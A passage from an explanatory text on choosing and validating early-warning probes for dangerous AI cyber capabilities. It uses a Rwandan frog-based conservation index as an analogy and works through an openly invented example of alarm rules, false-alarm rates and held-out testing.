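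A recent index based on frogs shows how a composite score can count similar information more than once. Glebsattel and Dehling (2026), in *An Anuran-Based Biotic-Integrity Index for Prioritizing Wetland Conservation Sites in Rwanda*, score each species for how restricted its range is, how threatened it is and how sensitive it is to changes in its habitat. They add the three scores for each species, then add up the species at each site. The scores have correlations of 0.55 to 0.65, and the authors explain that many mountain species count as threatened largely because they live in so few places. This may be acceptable for setting conservation priorities, but three such scores would be weaker evidence for an alarm than three independent ones. (The composite West Nile index drew on more varied evidence, from temperature to infected chickens.)

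Sites can also reach similar totals for different reasons. The farmland wetland at Butare scores 35 with 17 frog species, while the Rugezi marsh scores 38 with ten, because Rugezi's species tend to be rarer or more vulnerable. AI evaluators who combine probes should therefore publish each probe's result as well as the total.

### A worked selection for a cyber target

The numbers in this example are invented. The target is the ability to break into a company network without human help. The evaluators define the event as the first time a model, with its safeguards off, completes an attack on a fixed simulated network in at least two of ten attempts. They need seven months' warning, as in the earlier example of a developer's margin. They write all this down before looking at any scores.

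The evaluators have records of 54 model series, far more than any real evaluator is likely to have. Each series consists of one developer's successive models over two years. They use 30 of the series to choose the probes and set aside the other 24, which come from different developers, for a later test. The event occurred in ten of the 30.

They list six candidate tasks and count an alarm when a model first solves half of the problems in a task:

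| Candidate | Alarms before the event (of 10) | At least 7 months before (of 10) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on security terms | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Repair a faulty program | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Find a harmless planted bug | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Restore a misconfigured practice network | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Complete a long office project | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Complete half of the simulated attack | 10 | 2 | 0 |

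The evaluators discard the probe that uses half of the simulated attack because it gave enough warning only twice, even though it looks perfect if they ignore timing. They also discard the quiz because it raised an alarm in nearly every series.

The program-repair and bug-finding probes gave false alarms in almost the same series, so the evaluators keep only bug-finding, which gave fewer. The three remaining probes require different skills: finding weaknesses, managing a network and keeping to a long plan.

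They then decide how many of these probes a model must pass to trigger the alarm. A late alarm counts as a miss. The last column shows the results applied to 200 future series, with a base rate of 5% and the same costs as before.

| Rule | Timely warnings (of 10) | False alarms (of 20) | Expected loss in 200 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10 | 8 | $152 million |
| Two of three | 8 | 2 | $114 million |
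| All three | 4 | 1 | $247 million |

The evaluators choose "two of three". The best single probe, bug-finding, would lose $152 million. "Any one" would be cheaper if the base rate were above about 7% of series. A third of the 30 series reached the target, but only because the evaluators had included every known case. If they had used that share as the future base rate, they would have wrongly chosen "any one".

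Next they apply the unchanged rule to the 24 series they had set aside. It gives timely warning of four of the six events (67%) and false alarms in three of the 18 other series (17%). Both figures are worse than the 80% and 10% from the first 30 series, just as the mayfly did worse on new ponds. With only six events, the true share of timely warnings could be from about 22% to 96%.

At these rates, the expected loss in 200 series would be $190 million. That is half the $380 million the developer would lose by always adding safeguards or never adding them, so the set is worth using. If the evaluators adjust the pass marks to improve this result, they will need new series, because the 24 they used will no longer provide a fair test.

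Finally, they schedule a review in six months. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat results as valid for a limited period, because people often find better ways to use a model soon after its release. The evaluators agree to hold the review sooner if developers change their training methods, if every leading model passes one of the probes, or if progress speeds up, which would shorten the warning. At each review they run the simulated attack again and add any new events and non-events to their records.

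The Forum cautions that rigidly fixing a plan in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. But they can correct a flawed task without biasing the test if they record what they changed and when, and judge the new version only on models they had not yet tested.
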